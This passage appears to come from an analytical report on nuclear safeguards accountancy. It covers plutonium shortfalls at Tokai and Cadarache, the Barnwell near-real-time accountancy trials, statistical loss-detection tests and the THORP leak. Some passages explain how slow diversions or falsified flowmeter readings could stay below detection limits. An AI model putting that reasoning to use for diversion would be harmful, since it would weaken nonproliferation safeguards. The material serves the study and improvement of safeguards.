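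The French fuel plant at Cadarache had a similar problem. According to Kuperman and colleagues, its operator expected about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes when the plant closed in 2004. By 2009 dismantling crews had collected 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. The estimate had been wrong by up to 31 kg, almost four significant quantities. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards body, had reported an unacceptable MUF at the plant in 2002. In 2004 they accepted an explanation based on differing measurements and poorly defined old materials. Unrecorded holdup may also have contributed to that MUF, though nobody seems to have established this.

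### 206 kg between the reactor and the tank

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced a much larger discrepancy at the neighbouring reprocessing plant, which had been running since 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) described it as a 206 kg shortfall in the plutonium extracted. An agency report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn said this was enough for 25 bombs and gave the total extracted as 6,890 kg. The gap was about 3% of the plutonium that should have arrived.

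The 206 kg was a shipper-receiver difference, the gap between what a sender declares and what the recipient measures. Japan's science ministry (2003), in a Japanese-language report on improvements in accounting at the plant, defined it as the plutonium that power stations calculated they had sent minus the plutonium the plant measured after dissolving the fuel. Trade statistics can show a similar mismatch when one country's recorded exports differ from another's recorded imports, but here the sender had not measured anything. Fresh reactor fuel contains uranium and usually no plutonium. Plutonium forms inside the reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and some of it then fissions. The power company estimates what is left with a computer model of how the fuel burned. It cannot weigh the plutonium or take a representative sample, because the plutonium is locked inside intact, intensely radioactive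 fuel rods. The plutonium is first measured in the reprocessing plant's input tank, which receives the dissolved fuel.

OODA Loop's *Japan 'loses' 206kg of plutonium*, a summary of a news report, cited experts who found the gap surprisingly large because measurements of liquid plutonium are normally accurate to 1% or better. That accuracy applies to measurements in the tank and does not limit the error in the reactor calculation or the amount of plutonium that never reaches the tank.

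The plant's material balance started at the input tank, so its MUF could be close to zero while the shipper-receiver difference kept growing. For 2004, the year after the affair, CNIC obtained a MUF of only 1.0 kg for the plant. CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* lists 0.6 kg more plutonium at the plant than the books required. Neither figure accounts for plutonium that bypassed the tank.

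The 206 kg shortfall averages about 8 kg a year over some 25 years, or one significant quantity annually. Random errors would have partly cancelled over that time. The shortfall would grow at the same steady rate if a reactor model consistently overestimated the plutonium by a few per cent, if plutonium flowed steadily into the waste, or if someone diverted one bomb's worth every year.

### An explanation made of estimates

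In April 2003 the ministry reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg. A working group of officials from the government, the IAEA and the operator, by then renamed the Japan Nuclear Cycle Development Institute, had traced the other 147 kg to the following places.

| Item | Plutonium | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Difference announced in January | 206 kg | Reactor calculations minus input-tank measurements |
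| In liquid waste | 106 kg | Analysis of waste in storage tanks, plus an evaluation of waste already sent to be turned into glass |
| Lost by radioactive decay | 29 kg | Correction for plutonium that decayed before the fuel was dissolved |
| On hulls and other scrap metal | 12 kg | Neutron detector developed with Los Alamos |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg | Subtraction |

The largest item was plutonium that reached the waste tanks without being measured. A filter ahead of the input tank caught fine particles that had not dissolved with the fuel. When the operator rinsed the filter, these particles went straight to the waste tanks, along with some plutonium. The ministry found 94 kg of plutonium in the tanks and 17 kg in waste that had already moved to the glass-making plant, which it rounded to 110 kg in all. It then subtracted 4 kg that had passed through the input tank first and was therefore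 already in the accounts.

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Spent fuel can be stored for years before it is dissolved, and until 1994 the accounts left out this decay. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry blamed a computational error. That is a fair description of leaving out the decay, but missing the plutonium in the waste tanks was a measurement failure.

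The ministry said the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, was reasonable given errors in measurement and calculation, and that the IAEA had confirmed this. Lyman doubted the precision of the breakdown. Plutonium on hulls and in high-level waste is hard to measure, and the decay correction depends on how much plutonium-241 the fuel initially contained, which was uncertain. The ministry gave its figures to the nearest kilogram without error margins.

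His objection has some force, because the 59 kg is what remains after subtracting several uncertain numbers from another uncertain number. If the waste figure was good to 10% and the hull figure to 20%, for example, the remainder would have an error of about 11 kg. A systematic error of just 1% in the reactor calculations, which covered roughly 7,000 kg of plutonium, would add 70 kg. With an error that size, 59 kg is an unremarkable result for a plant where no plutonium was taken, as the ministry said. It would be equally unremarkable if someone had taken 8 kg or even 40 kg. Any search of this kind also risks bias, because investigators who start from a shortage look for places where plutonium might have gone and have less reason to look for errors that would make the shortage larger.

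The waste figure is the best supported part of the explanation, because inspectors had their own evidence before the ministry went public. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 on random sampling of the liquid waste. In 1998 the agency told Japan that the sampling results differed from the operator's declarations. While the plant was shut between 1997 and 2000, specialists from the agency, the government and the operator studied better ways to prepare and analyse the samples. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in January 2003 that the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any nuclear material from the plant.

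The plutonium accounts alone could not justify that confidence, so the ministry also pointed to seals, cameras, inspections, checks of the plant's design and visits to look for undeclared activities. These are good reasons to believe that the difference was innocent, and no evidence of theft or diversion has emerged at either Tokai plant. But correcting the accounts took about seven years from the sampling agreement, against a timeliness goal of three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. The ministry conceded that this was too long. A state that had removed plutonium could have offered much the same explanations during those years, and inspectors would have needed the same slow measurements to refute them.

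### Measuring scrap and sludge

Tokai had a third stock of poorly measured plutonium in the fuel scrap left over from decades of research and production. Press reports in the mid-1990s put it at between 100 and 150 kg. Los Alamos had developed a neutron counter for scrap. Some forms of plutonium split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the counter records how often neutrons arrive in groups, and analysts infer the mass from that. In dirty scrap, alpha particles from the plutonium strike moisture and light elements and produce extra neutrons, which make the groups harder to detect. For heavily contaminated scrap, Lyman gives a precision of 10 to 50%, compared with an international standard of 4%. Even at 10%, the standard error on 150 kg is 15 kg, which makes E 49 kg, or six significant quantities.

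The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap, so that a small sample would represent the whole and chemists could analyse it accurately. In 1998 the agency announced a five-year programme to make the material more uniform. Lyman, writing in 2005, could find no public account of its results.

A newer study shows that better instruments can reduce measurement uncertainty without purification. Tanigawa, Seya and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Report for Sludge Measurement by Nondestructive Assay (Plutonium Scrap Multiplicity Counter)*, measured sludge from liquid waste treatment at Tokai's plutonium conversion facility. The sludge is very uneven and contains a lot of sodium, iron and nickel. Chemical analysis is normally the most accurate method, but its uncertainty here was about 24% because a small sample could differ greatly from the rest of the container. The Japanese and American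 team put the whole container in a neutron counter of the type that Los Alamos had built for scrap and used gamma-ray measurements to determine which forms of plutonium it held. This cut the uncertainty to 6.5%.

The team checked the method against standard mixed-oxide powder, a standard sludge and computer simulations. It then compared its measurements with those from IAEA benchmark equipment, which estimates plutonium from gamma rays, and the results agreed within their uncertainties. The two instruments are less likely to share a bias because they rely mainly on different kinds of radiation. The operator now uses the method in its accounts.

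The 8 kg goal allows a sigma MUF of 2.4 kg. If the errors on all containers were shared and nothing else in the balance contributed, sludge measured to 24% would reach that limit at 10 kg of plutonium, and sludge measured to 6.5% would reach it at about 37 kg. The method would not have settled the glovebox dispute, because a glovebox several metres wide does not fit inside the counter that holds the sludge containers.

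## Barnwell: trials of near-real-time accountancy

The accounts at Tokai took years to correct, partly because staff could not properly measure the plutonium inside a running process. Near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) is meant to shorten this delay. The operator keeps the plant running, estimates the contents of tanks and columns using mostly existing instruments, and closes a balance every week, day or even hour. Inspectors then test the series of balances for signs of a loss. If somebody takes a large amount at once, the loss should appear in the accounts within days.

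American engineers tested near-real-time accountancy at the Barnwell plant in South Carolina, which Allied-General Nuclear Services had built but was not using to reprocess fuel. In 1980 they pumped uranium solution through the plant's plutonium equipment for a week at a time, deliberately removed some, and checked whether the accounts showed the loss. They detected removals of a few kilograms. Week-long runs could not test for a loss spread over a year, which both the arithmetic and later simulations suggest would be much harder to detect.

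### What a weekly balance gains

At Rokkasho's design capacity, about 144 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant each week. A 1% error on that is 1.4 kg, so E falls from 246 kg for an annual balance to 4.7 kg for a weekly one. On these figures, an inspector would almost certainly notice if 8 kg disappeared in a single week.

But the plant also has plutonium inside it, and the error in measuring that doesn't shrink when the balance period does. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, modelled a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year and about 450 kg of plutonium in process. They assumed that the operator could measure the contents of each section to within 0.5 or 1%, which gave an error of 2.1 kg for the whole inventory. Each balance uses two inventories, so for the 144 kg week

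σ² = 1.44² + 2 × 2.1² = 10.9

Sigma MUF is then 3.3 kg and E is 10.9 kg, again above the 8 kg goal. Rokkasho is smaller than the model plant. If its inventory error were proportionally smaller, at 1.6 kg, E would be 8.8 kg.

Weekly testing also multiplies false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, a plant where no material was taken would have a 93% chance of at least one a year. To keep the total for the year at 5%, the inspector has to raise the weekly threshold from 1.645 to about 3.1 times sigma MUF. The last two columns below show how this affects the chance of detecting 8 kg taken within one week.

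| Inventory error | Weekly sigma MUF | E | Detection, 5% false alarms per week | Detection, 5% false alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 kg | 4.7 kg | Over 99% | 99% |
| 1.6 kg | 2.7 kg | 8.8 kg | 91% | 46% |
| 2.1 kg | 3.3 kg | 10.9 kg | 78% | 25% |

Even 25% is much better than the 6% for an annual balance, and the alarm comes within about a week of the loss.

This is an abrupt diversion. In a protracted diversion, someone takes the same 8 kg in 52 weekly portions of about 154 g. Each portion is around a twentieth of the weekly sigma MUF, too small to show in a single balance, so the inspector has to add up the weekly balances. If the flow errors are independent from week to week, they combine to about 10 kg over the year, or 11 kg with the opening and closing inventories. E is then about 35 kg, and the chance of detecting the loss is about 18%. If every week has the same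 bias, the yearly error is 75 kg, the same as without weekly balances, and the chance of detection falls back to 6%.

In the model of Avenhaus and colleagues, the standard error over 60 weeks was 154 kg if nobody recalibrated the instruments and 20.8 kg if every week began with an independent calibration. The second figure is optimistic, because real calibrations share some of their errors. A real plant would lie between these cases, depending on how often its staff recalibrate the instruments and how independent the calibrations are.

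### The test runs

Los Alamos National Laboratory had used the Barnwell design for computer studies since 1976. The studies concentrated on the line that purifies plutonium because plutonium would be easier to steal there, according to an article in the laboratory's magazine, Los Alamos Science (1980). To get 1 kg of plutonium, a thief would need about 330 litres of lethally radioactive solution from the front of the plant, but only 4 litres from the end of the purification line, where the solution would need no special shielding.

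The simulated line processed 50 kg of plutonium a day, held about 40 kg and closed a balance every eight hours. For losses over a week or less, detection was limited mainly by errors in measuring the 40 kg inventory. After about a month, errors in measuring the flow became the main limit, and even in the best case the detection limit for a month was 9.7 kg, or 0.7% of the plutonium processed. Better measurements, including regular recalibration, raised the chance of detecting a 10 kg loss after 24 balances, or eight days, from 25% to 90%. Replacing the tall pulsed columns, in which the plutonium moves between two liquids, with centrifugal machines would have cut the plutonium held in that equipment by a factor of ten, which would have helped detect abrupt losses but not slow ones.

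The engineers then ran experiments on the purification line, because they lacked the money to run the whole plant. They circulated 400 to 500 kg of natural uranium through the line in a closed loop, as a substitute for plutonium. *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* (Cobb, Dayem and Baker, 1981) describes five of these week-long "miniruns". The plant's computer collected volumes, flow rates and concentrations every hour, mostly from instruments already installed for process control, and laboratory results were added as they arrived.

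The columns were the hardest part to measure, because nobody can weigh or sample their whole contents while they are working. The team estimated the uranium in each from the concentrations in the streams around it:

H = H_f C_f + H_p C_p + H_w C_w

C is the measured concentration in the feed, product and waste streams, and the three constants come from experiments and engineering models. At the end of two runs, the engineers drained the columns and measured what came out. The estimates were accurate to within 5 to 25% for single columns and about 10% for all four together.

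The first two runs served to debug the programs and collect normal data. In the third, everyone knew when the test removals would happen. In the fourth, the accounting staff did not. Cobb and colleagues give these examples of the results:

| Run | Uranium removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 kg at once from a storage tank | Strong alarm, loss estimated at 6.0 kg |
| 3 | 2.6 kg at once | Strong alarm, loss estimated at 3.1 kg |
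| 3 | 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kg, each at once | No alarm from any single balance |
| 3 | A slow overnight removal from the same tank | Strong alarms, with the start placed in the right hour and the end about two hours early |
| 4 | Two slow removals of 0.5 kg an hour | Strong alarms |
| 5 | 21 kg over 25 hours | Strong alarm, loss estimated at 24 kg |

The estimates for the first two removals were about 15 to 20% too high because the readings from the tank's online instruments differed from the laboratory analysis of the removed solution. During the fifth run a flowmeter had problems, but the staff could still close balances from the rate at which the feed tank emptied. Cobb and colleagues recommend such overlapping measurements, which also help locate a loss.

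The fourth run produced a third strong alarm, which nobody had planned. Uranium had escaped quickly into the waste stream without being measured. The balances could not distinguish this loss from the deliberate removals, since in both cases material had left without a record. At Tokai, plutonium had been going into the waste unrecorded in much the same way. An alarm of this kind is useful to an operator, but an inspector still has to find out where the material went.

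The trials showed that existing process instruments could reveal losses within hours, but the losses were large compared with the flow. A later run had a design flow of 6 kg of uranium an hour. If the earlier runs were similar, the "slow" removals of 0.5 kg an hour took about 8% of the flow. Someone who took 8 kg of plutonium a year from Rokkasho would be taking about 0.1% of the plant's plutonium flow.

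### From a series of balances to an alarm

Adding up the balances gives the cumulative MUF, or CUMUF:

CUMUF after n weeks = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFₙ

The intermediate inventories cancel, because each one is subtracted at the end of one week and added at the start of the next. This leaves the first inventory, plus the net flow over the whole period, minus the last inventory. CUMUF is therefore an ordinary balance over a longer period. An inspector can compare it each week with a threshold that rises as the flow errors accumulate.

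The same cancellation makes the MUFs of neighbouring weeks depend on each other. If staff overestimate the stock on Friday by 3 kg, this week's MUF comes out 3 kg too low and next week's 3 kg too high. In the 144 kg example, with independent flow errors, the correlation between neighbouring weeks is about −0.4. A shared calibration error has the opposite effect, because it pushes every week's MUF the same way. Many standard tests assume independent data, so an inspector who ignores these correlations will not get the false-alarm rate he intended.

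One remedy is to predict each week's MUF from the earlier ones and keep only the part that the prediction misses. For the second week this is

R₂ = MUF₂ − (c₁₂ / v₁) × MUF₁

where c₁₂ is the covariance of the two balances and v₁ the variance of the first. With a correlation of −0.4 and equal variances, R₂ is MUF₂ plus 0.4 times MUF₁. If the error on Friday's stock makes the two balances −3 and +3 kg, R₂ is only 1.8 kg, because the low figure in the first week was a warning that the second would probably be high. Each later week is corrected for all the weeks before it. Dividing every residual by its own standard deviation gives a series called SITMUF, for standardized, independently transformed MUF. If nothing is missing and the error model is right, these values are independent and scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

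Avenhaus and colleagues trace this method to K. B. Stewart, who proposed in 1958 starting each period from a weighted average of the book and measured inventories, with more weight on the more accurate one. When all the measurements are independent, the two procedures give the same residuals.

Page's test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 and which factories use for quality control, looks for a run of values that are slightly too high. It keeps a running score:

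S₀ = 0, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the week's standardized residual and k is an allowance for ordinary scatter. The score never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot build up a credit that hides a later loss. The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a plant with nothing missing has a false alarm about once in 18 years. Suppose eight weeks give these invented values:

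| Week | Residual x | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 2.8 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 3.5 + 2.1 − 0.5 | 5.1 (alarm) |

No single week comes near 3.1, the threshold a week-by-week test would need for a similar false-alarm rate. Likewise, when someone removed about 12 kg from the simulated Barnwell line over 43 eight-hour balances, testing each balance separately gave no alarm, while a cumulative sum gave one almost immediately.

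Page's test works less well against very slow theft. In the 144 kg example, with independent flow errors, a steady loss of 1.4 kg a week raises the residuals by one standard deviation. The alarm then takes ten or eleven weeks on average, by which time about 15 kg has gone. A loss of 154 g a week raises them by only a tenth of a standard deviation, less than the allowance k, so the score keeps dropping back to zero. The chance of an alarm during the year rises from about 5% to roughly 11%, below the 18% from adding up all 52 balances.

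### Real data from the sixth run

All these tests require knowing how large the errors are and how they are correlated. Beedgen (1988), in *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA*, tried to establish both for the sixth Barnwell run, in May 1981. PROSA is a computer program for testing series of balances. Beedgen drew a boundary around only the four pulsed columns and divided 95 hours of fairly steady operation into 19 balances of five hours each.

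If the plant had run exactly to its design, sigma MUF would have been 8.1 kg of uranium for one balance and 81 kg for all 19 together. The 81 kg is about 14% of the 570 kg that flowed through, compared with the 1% that the IAEA expects of a reprocessing plant. Most of this error came from the instrument that measured the feed's concentration, which had a systematic error of 14%. Beedgen estimated that for the CUMUF test to detect a loss spread evenly over the 95 hours with 95% probability, the loss would have to be about 40 times the error of a single balance. That is about 320 kg, more than half the uranium that passed through.

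The real data did not follow the design model. Readings of the column contents fluctuated, partly because the pulsing disturbed them, and inventory errors exceeded flow errors. The operator estimated the error of a column reading at 20 to 76%, much worse than the 10% that Cobb and colleagues had obtained for the four columns together. One column's instrument had also failed and read zero for about 60 hours.

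Beedgen assumed an error of 20% and set a 5% false-alarm probability for the whole series. Three tests, including CUMUF and Page's test, gave no alarm. A fourth, the Power One test, which adds up all the standardized residuals, gave an alarm at the eighth balance. The cause was an apparent gain of uranium, because the instruments on average showed more coming out of the columns than going in. The alarm disappeared when Beedgen raised the assumed error to 60%. There was also no alarm when he filled in the missing readings, averaged five hourly readings for each inventory and used an error of 25%.

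These corrections were reasonable, given the broken instrument and the operator's own error figures. But an inspector could not safely respond to alarms this way routinely, because overstating the errors can also hide a theft. The error estimates have to be made beforehand, from calibrations and runs in which nobody has removed anything. Beedgen reports no test removal in the sixth run, so his analysis shows how the tests perform on messy data but not how often they would detect a loss.

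### Why no test is best for every loss

Better evidence on detection rates comes from simulation. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) summarizes a workshop that set out a reference plant on which specialists could compare tests under the same conditions. About 95% of the plutonium in process was in about 25 tanks, where operators could measure it with established methods. The workshop left out the columns, assuming that the roughly 12 kg of plutonium in them stayed constant. It concluded that NRTA detected smaller losses than conventional accounting, and detected them sooner. But it acknowledged that its data were mainly simulated and called for trials under operating conditions.

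Avenhaus and colleagues extended the comparison by simulating 60 weekly balances at a 1,000-tonne plant. They assumed that nobody recalibrated the instruments and set the total false-alarm probability at 5%. The table shows how often each of four tests detected a loss of 50 kg, about six bombs' worth, out of a throughput of 15,000 kg.

| When the 50 kg was taken | CUMUF | Page's test on MUF | Each residual alone | Page's test on residuals |
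|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost evenly over all 60 weeks | 9% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Evenly over weeks 1–40 | 12% | 9% | 39% | 99.8% |
| Evenly over weeks 11–50 | 7% | 9% | 25% | 96% |
| In two six-week bursts | 9% | 9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Every fifth week, eight times | 9% | 9% | 55% | 99.9% |

Page's test on the residuals is nearly perfect in four of the five rows, but in the first its alarm rate is no higher than if nothing had been taken. This is because a calibration error that stays the same for 60 weeks adds the same amount to every week's MUF, and the transformation gradually estimates that amount and subtracts it. A theft that starts in week 11 shifts the MUF values, and the test detects the change. But if a thief takes the same small amount every week from the beginning, the loss looks like a calibration error, so the transformation removes it too. Even with a loss of 500 kg, Page's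 test on the residuals raised an alarm only 26% of the time, against 90% for CUMUF and 94% for Page's test on the untransformed balances.

The alarms behind the 99.8% in the second row come late. Because the thief is active from week 1, the test treats the losses as bias until he stops in week 40. The balances then drop, and the alarm follows at about week 50 on average. That is about ten weeks after the theft ends, while the IAEA's timeliness goal is one month. The test is much faster when the thief steals in bursts. When the first burst began in week 20, the alarm came at about week 23.

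Statistical theory explains the pattern. If an inspector knew in advance how a loss would be spread over the weeks, he could use the Neyman-Pearson lemma to weight each balance for the best chance of detection. A different spread needs different weights, and the inspector does not know the thief's plan. He can instead choose the test that does best against the plan that is hardest to detect. For a given total loss and false-alarm rate, that test is the sum of all the balances, ignoring the inventories in between. Weekly balances therefore cannot raise the guaranteed chance of detection above that of one balance over the whole period. They do allow earlier detection, and better detection of any thief who does not follow the hardest-to-detect plan.

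That second benefit could be large in practice. The cleverest plan requires a thief to take small amounts steadily for more than a year, and to start before inspectors have a clean record to compare with. A state that controls its own plant might manage this, but an employee who sees one opportunity or a government that suddenly decides it wants a bomb probably could not.

The inspector also has to decide how long to wait. The abstract of *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states that no test can offer both the most sensitive and the most timely detection. A test on the whole year's total uses all the data but gives no result until the year ends. In 1995 analysts ran eight tests on the flows and inventories expected at Rokkasho, again under a variety of loss scenarios. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013), a later paper from Los Alamos,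 compared once-a-year CUMUF testing with frequent tests on MUF and SITMUF over one and two years. It distinguishes "period-driven" testing, in which the inspector decides at fixed dates, from "data-driven" testing, in which the inspector decides after each new balance whether to raise an alarm or continue, and argues that the data-driven view suits NRTA.

Avenhaus and colleagues recommend running two tests side by side, one on the cumulative sum and one on the transformed balances. Each could have a false-alarm probability of 2.5%, which keeps the total within 5%. Running every available test would catch more patterns but would produce too many false alarms.

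The high detection rates in their table also depend on knowing the errors and correlations exactly, which is guaranteed in the simulation but not at a plant. If a calibration drifts in week 11, the transformed series will shift just as it would after a theft. They left the effect of such mistakes for further study, and the 2013 paper later examined how uncertainty in the estimated correlations affects the results. Annibal (1990), in *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy*, similarly concluded from work on the fast-reactor fuel reprocessing plant at Dounreay in Scotland that the tests give meaningful results only if the analyst knows in detail how the plant runs and how its staff calibrate the instruments. He noted that nobody had yet adopted a standard technique.

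*Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring* (Cipiti, Durán and colleagues, 2011) describes a computer model of a reprocessing plant with more than a hundred measurements, which used Page's test to set its alarms. Making the measurements less accurate in areas with little plutonium hardly changed the error of the overall balance, so better instruments there would help little. The model also connected the accounting alarms to the plant's physical security, so that a suspicious balance could put guards and door controls on alert before anyone had confirmed a loss.

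Avenhaus and colleagues assume in their simulations that the operator reports measurements truthfully. The IAEA cannot assume this, and NRTA makes its inspectors rely more on the operator, because hourly or weekly balances use far more of the plant's own readings than an annual inventory does. A state that can alter a flowmeter's readings by 0.1% can hide 8 kg a year at a plant of Rokkasho's size without having to evade any of the tests.

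## THORP: a leak that accountancy found after months

In 2004 and 2005, about 83 cubic metres of dissolved spent fuel leaked from a broken pipe onto the floor of a sealed cell at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England. The plant had been dissolving spent fuel from British, European and Japanese reactors since 1994, and the leaked fuel contained some 20 significant quantities of plutonium. Engineers at Barnwell had tested their accounts by removing known amounts of uranium. The leak amounted to the same test in a full-size plant, with real fuel and staff who did not know that anything was missing. The accounts revealed the loss only about eight months after the leak began, and they might never have revealed a loss of one significant quantity.

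### The broken pipe

The pipe fed one of the plant's two accountancy tanks, where the operator first measures the plutonium in the dissolved fuel. Each tank holds 23 cubic metres and hangs from the roof of the cell so that staff can weigh it. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), an account from the operator's own group of companies, traces the break to metal fatigue. Engineers had removed the blocks that kept the tanks from swaying because they feared the blocks would overload the cell walls in an earthquake. Calculations showed this was safe if staff stirred only full tanks, for three hours at a time, but the operating instructions did not stress the limit. From 1996 staff stirred the tanks for longer, and also when they were partly full, to see whether better mixing would make the plutonium measurements more accurate. The tanks swayed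 more, and the pipe eventually cracked, causing the largest loss in the plant's history.

Published estimates of the leaked plutonium and uranium differ. Lyman, writing a few months after the discovery, gave 190 kg of plutonium and 19 tonnes of uranium. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, put the amounts at about 160 kg and 22 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. Both accept a volume of about 83 cubic metres. At the usual concentration of 250 grams of uranium per litre, that volume would hold 20.8 tonnes, which is about midway between the two uranium estimates and so doesn't show which is right. The regulator's figures are probably more reliable, because it finished its report after the operator had recovered and analysed the liquid, whereas the 19 tonnes came from a balance calculation made before anyone had seen the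 leak. The regulator's plutonium estimate equals about 20 significant quantities, and Lyman's about 24.

### From first signs to discovery

THORP processed fuel in campaigns, each usually for one customer. After each one, staff calculated the shipper-receiver difference, the same comparison of reactor records with tank measurements that caused the trouble at Tokai. At THORP it normally stayed within ±0.45%. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reconstructed most of the following sequence from the company's board of inquiry report.

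| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | The pipe probably starts to leak | None |
| August 2004 | First campaign (14 July to 3 August) shows a difference of 0.59% | Staff do not consider it significant |
| 28 August 2004 | A sample from the cell's sump contains 50.1 g of uranium per litre | The laboratory faxes the result, but nobody enters it in the computer until the leak is found |
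| November 2004 | A second sump in the cell shows 9 g per litre | No sign that anyone acted |
| 15 January 2005 | The leak suddenly worsens; the sump level jumps 8 cm and the cell warms by 3°C | None |
| February 2005 | The second sump shows 61 g per litre | No sign that anyone acted |
| 17 March 2005 | Second campaign (9 September to 29 January) shows a difference of 3% | Staff suspect a calculation error |
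| 22 March 2005 | Early figures for the third campaign (31 January to 25 February) show no significant loss | Work continues; staff speed up the final calculations |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final results show differences of 3.9% and, for the third campaign, 9% | Managers learn of the problem and look up the sump samples |
| 15 April 2005 | Managers request a camera inspection over the weekend | Operations staff, not told why, postpone it |
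| 18 April 2005 | A mass balance shows about 19 tonnes of uranium missing | |
| 19–20 April 2005 | Staff shut the plant and find the liquid | |

The start date is approximate. After completing its inquiry, the company said the pipe might have been failing for four months before January, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Initial Thorp investigation shows opportunities were missed*. That would put the start too late, because the August sample already contained uranium. The magazine also assigns the 3.9% to the first campaign without explaining how the figure rose from 0.59%.

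Whichever figure is right for the first campaign, the differences fit the size of the leak. THORP usually processed 3 to 5 tonnes of uranium a day. If it ran continuously at 3 tonnes a day, it lost about 13 tonnes in the second campaign and about 7 in the third. The total of 20 tonnes is close to the amount on the floor. The accounts therefore showed roughly how much uranium was missing, although the third campaign's share appeared only days before staff shut the plant.

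### Late balances and a familiar explanation

Much of the delay was built into the timetable. Burrows and colleagues say that staff stopped the plant for a physical inventory at least every six months, and typically after each campaign. The second campaign lasted 143 days and its result came 47 days after it ended, so solution lost on the first day would have gone unreported for more than six months. The final result for the third campaign took another 48 days, even though staff were hurrying by then. They had wrongly concluded from that campaign's quick preliminary figure that the loss was confined to the second campaign.

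After the big break on 15 January, 61 days passed before the 3% difference appeared and 95 before anyone saw the liquid. The IAEA's detection goal for plutonium in irradiated fuel is three months. Lyman applies the one-month goal for separated plutonium, which seems too strict because the solution was still full of fission products. Measured from the previous summer, the delay exceeds both goals.

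The other cause was how staff read the results. They had some excuse for passing over the 0.59%. If ±0.45% was a 95% band, measurement error alone would produce a difference that large in about one campaign in a hundred. On the same assumption, 3% is about 13 standard errors from zero, which ordinary measurement error cannot explain. It had to be a real loss or a mistake in the calculation, and an independent check had already confirmed the number. The safeguards staff still blamed the complicated arithmetic, and everyone the board interviewed had believed that losses on this scale had to be a paperwork error. According to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), they trusted the all-welded pipework of a "new plant" and assumed that the sump alarm would warn them of any leak.

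The sump's level alarm was unreliable. Between July 2004 and March 2005 the gauge gave more than 100 spurious low-level warnings. It still read normal when the camera went in, and when staff reset it, the reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres. Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms teach operators to ignore alarms or switch them off, and THORP's sump is a fair example. Sampling was also unreliable. Staff often mistimed the procedure and sent the laboratory an empty pot, and five times during the leak they did not try again. Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* notes that the plant's safety case assumed staff would detect a leak within a few days.

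The THORP leak bears on the IAEA's argument that other safeguards can make up for weak accounting. The sump gauge and samples could have revealed the leak months before the accounts did, and the August sample contained evidence of it. But staff neglected them, and the accounts, though slow, proved more dependable. Lyman, otherwise a severe critic, credits the safeguards department with raising the first concern.

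### Whether one bomb's worth would have shown

By the regulator's figures, 8 kg of plutonium would have been in about 4 cubic metres of solution, along with 1.1 tonnes of uranium. In the second campaign, again at 3 tonnes a day, a loss that size would have caused a difference of about 0.26%, well inside the normal band. In the third, it would have caused a difference of 1.4%, three times the limit, because that campaign was less than a fifth as long. Short campaigns help for the same reason as frequent balances. But staff had dismissed a 3% difference, and they looked in the cell only after a second, larger one.

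A thief would find it extremely hard to carry off four cubic metres of this liquid, because it is intensely radioactive and sits behind heavy shielding. A state that controlled the plant could lay a pipe to divert it.

### The 29.6 kg that was not on the floor

On 17 February 2005, while the leak continued undetected, the annual audit of British nuclear material put Sellafield's material unaccounted for (MUF) at 29.6 kg of plutonium. Newspapers reported that this was enough for seven bombs. The science journalist Philip Ball pointed out in *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant* (2005) that the missing plutonium might not exist.

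The 29.6 kg was for the financial year 2003/04, which ended before the first signs of a leak, though it was easy to connect the two events afterwards. The environmental news site edie put the figure at about 0.5% of throughput, which implies a throughput of roughly 5,900 kg. With the IAEA's 1% standard error, sigma MUF would be 59 kg, and an honest site would report a figure at least this high in about three years out of ten. The UK Atomic Energy Authority called the result normal for plants of this kind. Dawn's *About 30kg of plutonium unaccounted for in UK* reports that a spokeswoman for the operator said some years showed an apparent gain and others an apparent loss. *Missing Pu*, a news report reposted on acamedia.info, gives the previous year's figure as 19 kg.

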